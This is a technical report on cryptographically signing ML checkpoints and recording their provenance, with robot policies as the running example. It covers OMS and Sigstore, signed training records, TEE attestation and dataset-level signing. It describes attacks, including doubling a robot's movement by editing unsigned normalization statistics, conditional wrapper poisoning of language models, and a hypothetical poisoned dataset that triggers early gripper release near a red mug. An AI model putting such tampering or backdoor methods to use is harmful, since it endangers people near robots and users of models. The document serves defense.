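A signed commit protects a checkpoint only while it stays in its git repository, and people often copy checkpoints to company servers, container images and robots without the git history. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) puts the signature in a separate file that people can copy along with the checkpoint. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published the specification in June 2025.

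A valid OMS signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or login approved an exact list of files, and that the files on disk match the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) treats the signature as a claim by identity A that model X has a certain digest. The recipient has to decide whether to trust A.

### Signing a checkpoint

Suppose a lab has trained a cube-stacking policy and saved it in a folder called "policy". Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains a free program that signs the folder with one command:

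```
model_signing sign policy
```

Sigstore's *model_signing* and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describe what the program does:

1. It computes a digest of every file in the folder, using SHA-256 unless the signer chooses another hash function.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a manifest. The manifest is an in-toto statement, a standard JSON format for claims about files.
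3. It puts the statement in an envelope format called DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
4. It signs the statement together with a label for the type of content.
5. It saves the envelope, the signature and the information needed to check them in a JSON file called a Sigstore bundle. The default name is model.sig.

In step 4, the program computes the following value, where ‖ again means that one value follows another:

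```
s = Sign(private key, "DSSEv1" ‖ length(type) ‖ type
                               ‖ length(statement) ‖ statement)
```

The type and the lengths prevent an attacker from passing off the same signed bytes as another kind of document.

For the cube-stacking policy, the statement would look roughly like this. The field and file names are simplified.

```
{
  "subject":   { "name": "cube-stacking", "sha256": "71c0..." },
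  "predicate": {
    "files": [
      { "name": "config.json",               "sha256": "a41e..." },
      { "name": "model.safetensors",         "sha256": "09bd..." },
      { "name": "preprocessor.safetensors",  "sha256": "5f72..." },
      { "name": "postprocessor.safetensors", "sha256": "e8c6..." }
    ],
    "ignored": [ ".gitattributes" ]
  }
}
```

The weights are in model.safetensors. The preprocessor and postprocessor files hold the statistics for scaling the policy's inputs and outputs. The digest under "subject" is a root digest for the whole model, computed from the files' digests. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a preview version of the program, can print this value on its own.

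The readme in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the individual files as the statement's subjects, but the documentation for the same version puts them in the predicate. Anyone writing their own verifier should therefore check the layout in a real signature file first.

### Checking the files

A downloader who has the folder and the signature file runs a second command:

```
model_signing verify policy \
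  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "releases@lab.example" \
  --identity_provider "<address of the login service>"
```

The program checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on disk and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest. Red Hat tried this on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM language model. Verification succeeded on the original files and failed after the tester deleted config.json.

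Signing each file separately would not have caught the deletion. It would also let an attacker combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, since each file would still have a valid signature. The manifest prevents this by specifying the complete set of files.

The signer decides which files the signature covers. By default, the program excludes only git's own files, such as .gitattributes, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. The signer can exclude others, which is harmless for a readme but not for a file that affects how the robot moves. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer excluded, and the verifier can skip them automatically. A downloader who sees "Verification succeeded" should also read the list of excluded files.

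The same version added an option to ignore files that are on disk but not in the manifest, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. This is convenient if the downloader has saved notes in the folder, but risky if the robot's software automatically loads any optional configuration file it finds, because an attacker could add one.

Signing may fail on checkpoints downloaded from Hugging Face. The signing program stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (a file that only points to another file), and Hugging Face's download cache normally consists of such links. A LeRobot user therefore has to allow symbolic links or download the checkpoint to an ordinary folder.

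### Keys, certificates and logins

An OMS signer can use a bare key pair, a certificate from a company's own authority, or Sigstore's "keyless" method, which replaces the long-lived key with a login.

| | Bare key | Company certificate | Keyless Sigstore signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs beforehand | The signer's public key | The company's root certificate | The signer's identity and login provider, and Sigstore's root keys |
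| Whom the verifier trusts | Whoever supplied the public key | The company's certificate authority | The login provider, and Sigstore's certificate authority and log |
| What a thief needs | The private key | The private key | Access to the signer's login |
| How to stop the thief | Tell every verifier to reject the key | Revoke the certificate and make sure verifiers know | Recover the account and reject signatures from the affected period |
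| Public record of signatures | None | None | Identity and time of each signature |

With a bare key, the bundle may include the public key, but the program still requires the verifier to supply a trusted copy separately. Certificates make it easier to change keys, since a company can issue a new signing certificate under the same root without its customers having to do anything.

If someone steals either kind of private key, verifiers cannot tell the owner's old signatures from the thief's, as with GPG keys, so the owner has to sign every policy again with a new key. Version 1.1.0 also supports keys kept on hardware devices. An intruder can't copy such a key, but may be able to use it while the device is plugged in.

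In keyless signing, the signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The program creates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. The certificate then expires, but the bundle includes proof that the log recorded the signature while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that anyone can use that proof to check the signature later.

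This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but someone who takes over the signer's account can log in and get a genuine certificate. The log lets a company notice when a rogue insider signs a model in its name, provided someone is watching. It does not prevent the release, although Sigstore suggests that it does. The readme for version 1.1.1 advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity, and Sigstore was still developing a tool for this in October 2025.

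The log does help after a theft. If a lab knows that an intruder had its account from Monday to Wednesday, it can tell users to reject signatures from those three days and accept the others. The users would have to apply that rule themselves.

The verifier must specify both the identity and the login provider, because more than one provider can confirm the same email address. For its Granite models, IBM gives an IBM email address and IBM's own login service. It capitalizes the address in the command but not in the text above it, and a program that requires an exact match would accept only one of the two spellings.

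The public log contains the signer's identity, the time and a digest of what they signed, but not the model. Nobody can remove an entry. A hobbyist who signs with a personal account permanently publishes their email address, and a company that signs reveals that it was preparing something that day. A lab can avoid naming a person by signing from an automated build system. The certificate then identifies the repository and the script that ran, and anyone who can edit that script can sign as the lab. Organizations can also run a private Sigstore service, but outsiders then cannot inspect its log.

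OpenSSF recommends Sigstore for most signers, which seems right for a lab that publishes policies openly. A factory whose robots have no internet connection is probably better off with a company certificate. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) suggests keys or certificates for isolated systems because keyless verification relies on Sigstore's public services.

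### How an unsigned scale can double a movement

A robot policy usually outputs numbers without units, and the robot's software converts them into movements using the normalization statistics. A common conversion is

```
movement = output × standard deviation + mean
```

Suppose the policy controls how far the gripper moves to the left. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation, which sets the scale, is 0.04 m. If the policy outputs 0.5, the gripper moves 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 m, or 2 cm. If someone changes the standard deviation to 0.08 m, the policy still outputs 0.5 for the same cube, but the gripper moves 4 cm and would hit a wall 3 cm away.

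Some policies use the smallest and largest values instead, and the same attack works on them. With a range from −0.04 to 0.04 m, an output of 0.5 gives (0.5 + 1) / 2 × 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.02 m. Doubling both ends of the range changes the result to 0.04 m.

The policy may correct part of the error when the next camera image shows that the arm has gone too far. But many policies send a sequence of movements before they use another image, so the arm could make several oversized movements first. An attacker could also edit the statistics for the inputs, which would make the policy act on incorrect joint positions.

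The weights' digest reveals the edit only if the statistics are stored in the same file as the weights. Older LeRobot policies kept both in model.safetensors, so changing the scale changed that file's digest. Since late 2025, LeRobot has saved the statistics in separate preprocessor and postprocessor files. Checkpoints from openpi, the software released with π₀, keep them in norm_stats.json, and the open policy OpenVLA keeps them in config.json. In these three layouts, an attacker can double the scale without changing the weights' digest.

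An OMS signature over the whole folder, unlike one over the weights alone, would catch the edit because its manifest includes the statistics file. Signing the whole folder doesn't help if the robot's software replaces the saved statistics when it loads the policy, for example with those of a local dataset. In that case the local dataset needs protection too.

### Evidence from language models

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested a related attack on language models and vision-language models. They left the weights unchanged but modified the wrapper, a script that prepares the model's input and edits its output, and the metadata that the wrapper reads. The wrapper altered the model's answers only when both files matched a hidden condition, so inspecting either file alone was less likely to reveal the attack.

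The alteration was harmless text, such as a banner. In the main test of five models, the text appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs. When the developers signed the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and metadata, it still appeared in 75% to 82% of outputs. The reason for the drop is unclear, since this kind of signing doesn't check the files that the attacker changed.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the attack. On five of seven benchmarks, the models' scores changed by less than one percentage point.

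Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the full set of files blocks the attack. They base this on how signatures work, not on measurements. Their argument is sound for files changed after signing, but it doesn't cover a dishonest publisher who signs the altered wrapper along with everything else.

Robot policies have the same weakness, because they also depend on small files that process their inputs and outputs. The percentages don't apply to robots, though, because a robot's output is a movement and not text. Someone attacking a robot may not need a hidden condition, since doubling the scale only requires editing one number.

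Some of the code that affects a policy is also outside the checkpoint folder. Robot owners install the LeRobot library separately, so an OMS signature on the checkpoint does not cover it. They need to verify the library and their own control scripts as well.

### A valid signature on the wrong policy

Kliukovkin points out that a verifier who checks only the signer's identity will accept anything that identity has ever signed. An attacker could therefore pass verification without changing a file. As with signed commits, they could bring back an older version, such as a policy that the lab withdrew because it dropped heavy objects. They could also supply the lab's policy for a different robot arm.

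The manifest includes the model's name, but a verifier may not check it. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches subjects purely by digest and makes the name optional. Kliukovkin therefore proposes that verifiers check the model's name and, where available, its version along with the signer. Verifiers would still need a way to learn which version is the latest. A robot owner who wants one particular policy can avoid this problem by recording its root digest.

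The signature also doesn't show who trained the policy. For example, NVIDIA's documentation explains how to use NVIDIA's certificate to check a signature on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model by Meta. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files, but the user still has to trust NVIDIA that the model came from Meta.

The timing of the signature also matters. Google (2025) wrote that users can verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. This holds only if nobody altered the model between training and signing. In a July 2026 OpenSSF podcast, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the model signing project, mentioned interns who had sabotaged other interns' training by altering a saved checkpoint from which the training job then continued. If a team signed the resulting model, the signature would still be valid. Signing each intermediate checkpoint when it was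 saved, and checking the signature before training resumed, would have stopped this unless the saboteur could also sign.

### From version 1.0 to plans for version 2

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the signing program on April 4, 2025, after about a year of work with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the program was needed because the team that trains a large model is often not the team that uses it, and nothing on a public hub showed that an uploaded model was the one its trainers had intended to release.

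Version 1.0 caused compatibility problems because some companies had already started signing models in one of the project's test formats, and the new version used a different one. Version 1.0.1 restored support for verifying the older signatures, which meant deliberately reproducing the earlier version's bugs. NVIDIA had begun signing in March, a month before version 1.0, so its first signatures were probably in the older format.

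This experience was one reason to write a specification. Another was that the program is in Python, and developers working in languages such as Go, C++ or Rust wanted to write their own implementations. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* on June 25, 2025. Version 1.1 of the program followed in October, with support for hardware keys, private Sigstore services and BLAKE3 hashing. In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 to be released soon.

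For version 2, the developers want to attach further signed claims to a model, such as a test score or a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another. In the current format each claim needs its own file, so a model with a long history could come with dozens of files. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by ralphbean, compares separate files with a proposal to put each claim on its own line in a single file and tie them all to the model's root digest. Maruseac noted that anyone could delete a line from the single file. If someone removed a bad test result, the remaining claims would still verify, so the developers would also need to sign the complete list.

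OpenSSF also plans to support datasets. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing in Python, proposed recording models, datasets and related files in one manifest. The signing program already treats a model as a folder of files, so a contributor could probably sign a finished LeRobot dataset with it today. The manifest would mislabel the dataset as a model, but the digests would be correct.

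### Who signs their models

| Publisher | Who signs, and when | Whose identity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC hub | NVIDIA, just before publication | NVIDIA's, through a company certificate | All models that NVIDIA publishes there, since March 2025 |
| Kaggle, Google's data science site | The hub's software, during upload | The uploader's Kaggle account, through Sigstore | Prototype in 2025; Maruseac described it as working in July 2026 |
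| IBM's Granite models | IBM | An IBM address, through Sigstore | IBM calls it experimental |

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major hub to offer model signatures. Users see a "Signed" badge on the model's page and can download the signature file.

Kaggle's method takes less effort. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), authors upload a model as usual and the hub signs it in the background. Contributors of robot data rarely sign anything by hand, so a robot hub would probably get far more signatures this way. But as with the "Verified" badges on Hugging Face, an intruder with full control of the hub could sign as any user. Kaggle's signatures appear in Sigstore's log, so a user could still discover a forged one.

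OpenSSF writes that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. That depends on the hub correctly identifying Meta's account. If an impostor registers a similar name, the hub will sign the impostor's uploads too.

It is unclear whether any widely used robot policies carry an OMS signature where people normally download them. NVIDIA's announcement covers NGC and doesn't mention its robot model GR00T, which many users download from Hugging Face. OpenVLA and most LeRobot policies are also on Hugging Face, and openpi's checkpoints are on Google's cloud storage. Sigstore designed its library so that Hugging Face could integrate it, but Maruseac's July 2026 list of hubs that had adopted it included only NVIDIA and Kaggle.

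A downloader can check whether a policy has a signature by looking for a file named model.sig or one ending in .sigstore. Publishers can sign a checkpoint on their own computer and upload the signature with the other files, without waiting for the hub.

### Who checks the signature

Maruseac and colleagues advised checking a model when it is uploaded to a hub, when a developer chooses it for an application and when someone builds another model from it. For a robot policy, the hub, the robot's owner and anyone who fine-tunes the policy would each check it. If only the hub checks, users have to trust the hub's badge and have no protection against later changes to their own copies.

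Few of these checks happen automatically. In July 2026, Kliukovkin found that enforcing signatures on downloaded models "remains manual", even though publishers had begun signing them. The study looked at KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers. By default, KServe downloads whatever the storage server returns and starts the model without verifying it.

An add-on from the Sigstore project can check OMS signatures before a model starts, and Red Hat includes it in one of its products. An administrator has to mark each application that needs the check. The add-on checks files already on disk and has no information about where they came from. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into the KServe component that downloads the model, and the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in July. Hashing during the download would add less than 0.1% to the delivery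 time of a large model.

The proposal has two modes. In "enforce" mode, the model does not start if the signature is wrong, missing or impossible to check. It must reject unsigned models because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. In "warn" mode, the model starts anyway and the administrator gets a message. Kliukovkin says that warn mode gives no protection and should only be a temporary step.

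If a system refuses to start when verification fails, an attacker could block startup by damaging a file. For a robot arm, not starting is usually better than running an altered policy, but a robot that people depend on might need a verified older policy to fall back on.

NVIDIA's NIM, a packaged system for running models, compares checksums automatically but does not verify the OMS signature. Users have to do that by hand, following NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. They look up a 64-character profile identifier, find the matching version in a configuration file, and download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate before they run the check. This verifies a separate copy of the model, so users still rely on NIM's checksums to establish that the running system has the same files.

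The certificate also comes from an NGC address, so the check does not protect against an intruder who controls NGC completely. A careful company would download the certificate once, confirm its fingerprint with NVIDIA through a channel other than NGC, and keep that copy.

Robot developers could make verification automatic with a short startup script:

```
model_signing verify key policy \
  --signature model.sig --public_key lab.pub \
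  && ./start_robot.sh
```

The && means that the robot starts only if the first command reports success. A bug in version 1.0 of the program made it print that verification had passed and report success even when the signature was wrong, so the script would have started the robot with an altered policy. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

The script still leaves a gap between the check and the start. Kliukovkin found the same gap in KServe, where if the model crashes and only the model restarts, KServe reloads the files without checking them again. A robot that reloads its policy after every fault would have the same weakness unless it ran the whole script each time. Anyone who can edit files on the robot could also replace lab.pub or delete the script's first command.

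The software that loads the policy could check the signature itself. Maruseac hopes that general machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch will eventually reject models with bad signatures, but in July 2026 this was still a plan. LeRobot could do this sooner for robots. It already downloads the checkpoint and reads the statistics files, so it could check them all against one manifest before sending the first command to the arm.

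## Can signed records tie a policy to the data and training that produced it?

An OMS signature ties a checkpoint to its publisher, but the manifest lists only the finished files. To find out whether a policy learned from a particular dataset, a robot owner also needs a signed record of the training run, which can identify each dataset by its digest. Unless the training ran under an independent check, the owner has to trust the trainer that the record is true and complete.

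### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, divides signed claims about models into three kinds. The examples are for the cube-stacking policy.

| Kind of claim | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest | The checkpoint's root digest is 71c0... |
| Provenance | Process P produced model X from inputs I | The lab's training script produced the policy from these two datasets |
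| Property | Model X has property P | The policy stacked the cube in 46 of 50 trials |

Each claim also includes "as attested by identity A", so accepting it means trusting A. A lab could still sign "46 of 50" when only 20 trials succeeded. If a claim turns out to be false, the recipient can trust A less in future.

CoSAI also describes three maturity levels. At level 1, an organization signs each model as a single object, as OMS does now. Most robot datasets have not yet reached this level. At level 2, signatures refer to one another, so a user can trace a fine-tuned policy back to its base model and datasets. Level 3 adds detailed records of training and testing, which software can use to accept or reject models automatically.

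### Naming the inputs by hash

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an OpenSSF framework that includes a format for provenance claims. SLSA recommends this format but does not require it. Like an OMS manifest, the claim is an in-toto statement. For the cube-stacking policy, it would look roughly like this, with some fields simplified:

```
{
  "subject": { "name": "cube-stacking", "sha256": "71c0..." },
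  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": { "steps": 100000, "seed": 7 },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "hub/lab/cubes-a",    "sha256": "3e1b..." },
        { "uri": "hub/mia/cubes-b",    "sha256": "c97d..." },
        { "uri": "git/lab/train-code", "sha256": "50fa..." }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder":  { "id": "lab.example/trainer" },
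      "metadata": { "startedOn": "...", "finishedOn": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the checkpoint that training produced. Its digest matches the root digest in the OMS manifest, so both documents refer to the same checkpoint. Each input has an address, which helps a reader find the dataset, and a digest, which shows whether the owner has edited it since.

A useful record for a robot policy would also list the base model, the LeRobot version and the settings for altering images during training. The format requires a complete list of inputs only on a best-effort basis, so a policy's record could leave out an entire dataset, which is a bigger gap than a missing helper script in ordinary software.

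CoSAI recommends signing once when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

### Why the record is the trainer's word

If a trainer uses 401 datasets but lists only 400, every digest in the record can be correct and the signature valid, so checking them won't reveal the omission. An older version of the SLSA format described this limit as having "no option but to trust the builder".

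An outsider could repeat the training and compare the resulting weights. This takes as much computation as the original run, and the weights may not match even if the trainer was honest. Graphics processors often add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding and therefore the digest of the weights.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, repeat only a small sample of the run. Training consists of many small updates. Each update starts from the current weights θᵢ, the optimizer's state sᵢ (running averages that guide the next step) and a batch of data dᵢ, and computes

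```
f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)
```

A program that runs beside the training job records a short fingerprint of each of these values, signs the record and links it to the previous one. It also recomputes a random sample of the updates. If the trainer tampers with k updates and the program recomputes a fraction p of all updates, the chance that it misses every tampered one is about (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, a trainer who tampers with 100 updates escapes detection about 37% of the time, and one who tampers with 500 escapes less than 1% of the time.

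In tests on language models, Liu and Sharma detected nearly all attacks that were large enough to poison a model by repeating 1% of the training updates. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier who has the training data can also check that the trainer left out a particular sample. A robotics lab could use this to show that its new policy did not learn from a dataset it had withdrawn.

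The recording program runs on the trainer's own computer, which is the method's weak point. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program to hide its signing key, and they assume that the trainer cannot copy or modify it. Cryptographers have broken many schemes that hide keys this way, so a determined trainer might be able to forge a record. The method should also work for robot policies, since they learn through the same kind of updates, but it was tested only on language models.

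Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a trainer prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, would remove the need to trust the trainer's computer, but they are still very slow. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, an older image classifier.

### Atlas: training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or change. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program that ran inside it. The owner of a policy then relies on the chip maker, instead of the trainer, for evidence of which program ran.

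Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use TEEs to document a model's whole history. They assume that a company trains the model on someone else's behalf and may be dishonest. Their system works as follows:

1. A program at the training company hashes every dataset, model and configuration file that enters the job.
2. The training code runs inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a complete operating system.
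3. When the job ends, the program hashes the outputs. It signs a record of the inputs, outputs and software with a key that the TEE generated.
4. The record includes the hash of each input's own record, which links the policy to its merged dataset and the merged dataset to its sources.
5. The program sends the record to a public log, an extended version of Sigstore's. The log also stores the expected digests of approved files and software.

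A verifier checks the signatures and digests, then the evidence from the TEE, and then follows the links back as far as its own rules require.

Atlas requires trust in the log's operator, the verifier and the hardware, but not in the hub, the training company or the people who supply data and models. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing or power use. That exclusion is reasonable for a large cloud company, but many robotics labs train on a machine in their own building. A dishonest lab would therefore have physical access to the hardware that is supposed to attest to its training.

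The prototype added less than 8% to training time when its developers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, and a model that ranks search results. They call these measurements preliminary.

A bigger problem for robotics is that Atlas's hardware evidence does not cover GPU calculations, and most policy training happens on the GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues criticize this gap and Atlas's hashing of whole files. If a dataset is too large for the TEE's memory, the training job reads samples from an ordinary disk, and whoever controls the machine could change a sample after Atlas has hashed the file.

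Their own system combines Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that has its own TEE. It hashes each sample at the moment the job reads it. Training reads samples in random order, so the system multiplies the hashes together:

```
total = h(sample₁ ‖ 1) × h(sample₂ ‖ 2) × ...   (mod a large prime)
```

The total is the same in any order, and the numbers prevent an attacker from swapping two samples unnoticed. Training GPT-2, a small language model, took 425 minutes with this method and 401 without it. Dataset preparation slowed down more, from 236 seconds to 379, because the work on each sample was light compared with the hashing. The comparison runs also used a TEE, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the TEE itself.

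Neither system yet covers training across several machines, which the largest robot policies may need. For GPUs without a TEE, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model's state in a processor's TEE and recomputing a sample of the GPU's results there.

Even complete hardware evidence shows only that a certain program trained on certain bytes. A dishonest trainer could add bad episodes to a listed dataset before the job starts, and the record would contain the digest of the altered dataset. To detect the change, a verifier needs to compare that digest with one the contributor signed.

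### Sentry: checking contributors' signatures during training

Batches for training usually mix samples from many contributors, which makes it hard to check one contributor's signature as the data arrives. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, solve this with a lattice hash, a type of hash that can be added up. For two sets of samples A and B with no sample in common,

```
LtHash(A and B together) = LtHash(A) + LtHash(B)
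```

Each contributor hashes every sample, adds the hashes and signs the total. During training, the GPU keeps a running total of the hashes for each contributor. After one pass through the data, the software compares these totals with the signed ones. A contributor who deletes an episode can subtract its hash and sign the new total without rehashing the rest.

Increasing the number of sources from 1 to 128 lengthened authentication by only 15%, and checking all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds. The digests and source labels added 5% to 6.5% to the size of the two test datasets, one of small images and one of text. Sentry also signs and checks models on the GPU. It hashed them up to 269 times faster than a CPU program, with the largest gain on a 1.6-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

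For Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi assume that contributors sign honestly, that the certificates linking keys to people are sound, and that the trainer's computer is secure. Sentry therefore protects a trainer from a tampered download but gives outsiders no evidence about what the trainer did. Gan and Ghodsi suggest combining it with systems such as Atlas, which would provide that evidence.

Sentry would need several changes for robot data. Its digest for an image covers only the pixels, so a robot version would have to include the joint positions, actions and task label. Sentry hashes images after decoding, and two video decoders can convert colors slightly differently, so unaltered data could fail the check. Its totals are also only 64 bytes long, while the lattice hash it builds on normally uses 2,048. The extra length matters because an attacker who can choose many samples at once can match a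 short total much more easily than an ordinary digest.

### A draft standard from training data to output

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for the whole chain. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It has a single author, at the London company CyberSecAI, and is not an IETF standard. Its expiry date was October 2, 2026, and there seems to be no newer version. Another draft, the IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), defines signed claims about model parameters and the origin of training data.

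In Sharif's design, the trainer hashes every document in the training data and signs the root of a hash tree. The signature on the weights includes the hash of that signed record. Another record describes the deployment, and the deployed model signs each output. The draft also has an optional record for compressed models. A verifier can start from one output and follow the hashes back to the training data.

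The hash tree lets a trainer prove that a demonstration was in the dataset, but not that one was absent. The record also has a field for poison screening, with the method, the date and the number of documents flagged. The trainer fills in this field, so "0 flagged" could mean that the data was clean, that the method was weak or that nobody ran the screening.

A robot that receives its movements from a remote server could use signed outputs to check that each sequence of actions came from the expected deployment and was a response to its latest camera image. The draft recommends accepting outputs within 300 seconds, which suits a chatbot, but a robot arm should reject a movement that is even a few seconds old.

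### An invented example: one poisoned dataset among 400

Suppose 150 contributors publish 400 datasets of household tasks, each with 50 episodes. A curator merges them into one collection. Three labs train policies on it, and other people fine-tune those policies into eight more. Everyone signs their part:

| Signer | What they sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 150 contributors | The root digest of each dataset they recorded | 400 |
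| Curator | The 400 input digests, the edits, the episodes left out, and the digest of the merged collection | 1 |
| Three labs | The digests of the collection, base model and code, the settings, and the digest of the finished policy | 3 |
| Three labs | An OMS manifest of each checkpoint | 3 |
| Fine-tuners | The digests of the original policy, their own data and the new policy | 8 |

If the labs use TEEs, the hardware also signs evidence for each training run.

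A user then finds that someone has poisoned one dataset. In 12 of its 50 episodes, the robot opens its gripper early whenever a red mug is in view. Investigators can find the affected policies in three searches:

1. They search the curators' records for the dataset's digest and find the merged collection.
2. They search the training records for the collection's digest and find the three labs' policies.
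3. They search the fine-tuning records for those policies' digests and find the other eight.

If the records are in a public log, this could take minutes, and the investigators can warn the owners of all 11 policies. They can also check whether the contributor's signature covers the bad episodes. If it does, the contributor, or someone with access to their key, signed them. If it doesn't, someone changed the data later.

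The search would miss any policy whose trainer kept no record or left the collection out of the record. It would also miss a copy of the dataset that someone re-encoded and uploaded under another name, unless they recorded the original digest. Some of the 11 policies may be unaffected, and all 11 are unaffected if the curator's record lists the 12 bad episodes as excluded.

The records also allow an estimate of how often each policy's training used the bad data. If every episode has 600 frames, the collection has 12 million, of which 7,200 are bad. A run of 100,000 updates with 64 randomly chosen frames each would use about 3,840 bad frames.

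This number doesn't measure what the policy learned from them. Every update changes the same weights, and the effect of a frame depends on all the updates before it. Later demonstrations with red mugs may have corrected the fault, or the policy may have learned to drop any red object. The bad data's small share, 0.06% of frames, is not reassuring. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents could compromise language models of any size tested, though the number for robot demonstrations may be very different.

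To measure the dataset's effect on the policy, a lab would have to retrain the policy without it and compare the two versions on a robot. It would need to train several policies each way, because policies trained on identical data also differ by chance. Placing a red mug in front of the robot is much easier, but this test works only because the investigators already know what to look for.

Tracing is harder when the investigation starts from the behavior. CoSAI suggests that if a model turns out to be biased, auditors can follow its lineage to find the compromised data. But if a robot starts dropping mugs, the policy's lineage may list 400 datasets without showing which one is responsible.

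### Hobbyists, pseudonyms and missing data

The example assumes that 150 people sign correctly, which is unlikely if each has to look after a private key for years. CoSAI describes short-lived certificates like Sigstore's as an emerging alternative. With these, a contributor would only have to log in.

Some contributors will still sign nothing. CoSAI expects organizations to work with partners at different levels of maturity and to keep whatever partial verification is possible. When downloading an unsigned dataset, the curator could sign its digest and the date. Investigators could then trace the dataset forward to the policies trained on it, but they would have no evidence about what happened before the download.

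Contributors who use pseudonyms can sign too. Signatures can show that the same account published 20 good datasets and then a bad one, and curators can then stop trusting that account. But its owner can open another, so the risk of losing trust does little to deter someone who hasn't built a reputation. A curator could limit how much data comes from new accounts, inspect their episodes more closely, and sign the collection under a real name so that an identifiable person is responsible for the selection.

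If a dataset is deleted, the training record still contains its digest, which investigators can use to identify a surviving copy but not to reconstruct the data. A trainer who kept a copy can still inspect it, but keeping it may conflict with the contributor's reason for deleting the data, for example that a video shows a family member at home. In that case the trainer could delete the video and keep its digest, the task label and a note of why it was deleted. Edited datasets cause less trouble if the contributor signs each new version and includes the digest of the previous one.

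The number of records also grows with every merge and every fine-tuned policy. Storage is unlikely to be the limit, since a signed Sentry record with a single digest for a model takes 558 bytes. At a similar size, 400 records would need about 220 kilobytes, far less than one episode of video. Finding and checking the right records takes more effort. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest keeping signatures and proofs in the public log, descriptions in a searchable database and large files in ordinary storage, with hashes linking the three. Their software also keeps track of which records it has already checked, which cut verification time by up to half in early tests. A lab that fine-tunes the same base policy every week would then need to check the 400 original signatures only once.

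## Does a signature survive fine-tuning, adapters and quantization?

An OMS signature covers an exact list of files, so it stops matching a checkpoint as soon as anyone changes a weight. It remains valid for the original files, but many robots run modified ones. For example, users usually fine-tune SmolVLA, a small open robot policy, from a pretrained base, according to *smolvla base libero*, a model card on Hugging Face.

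Whoever modifies a policy can sign the result. The new signature identifies who published the modified files, but that person could also sign an unrelated or backdoored policy and describe it as a fine-tuned copy of a trusted base. How well a user can check that description depends on the kind of modification.

### Fine-tuned weights

Full fine-tuning changes most of the numbers in the weights file. The trainer can name the base model in a signed training record, but the user usually has to trust that the trainer named the right one.

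A user who has both the original and the fine-tuned policy can compare their weights, which usually stay fairly close during fine-tuning. Shang, Li and colleagues propose checking a model's lineage from how its knowledge changes during fine-tuning (*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*). Such methods can support a claim of ancestry, but they don't show that the fine-tuning was harmless, since a backdoor may need only small changes.

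### Adapters loaded beside a signed base

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model without changing its files. In LoRA, the most common type, the trainer leaves each large matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The policy then uses

```
W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A
```

where r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets the adapter's strength. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and r = 64, A and B contain 128,000 numbers instead of a million. Hugging Face uses r = 64 and α = 64 in its LeRobot example for SmolVLA, so the adapter is added at full strength.

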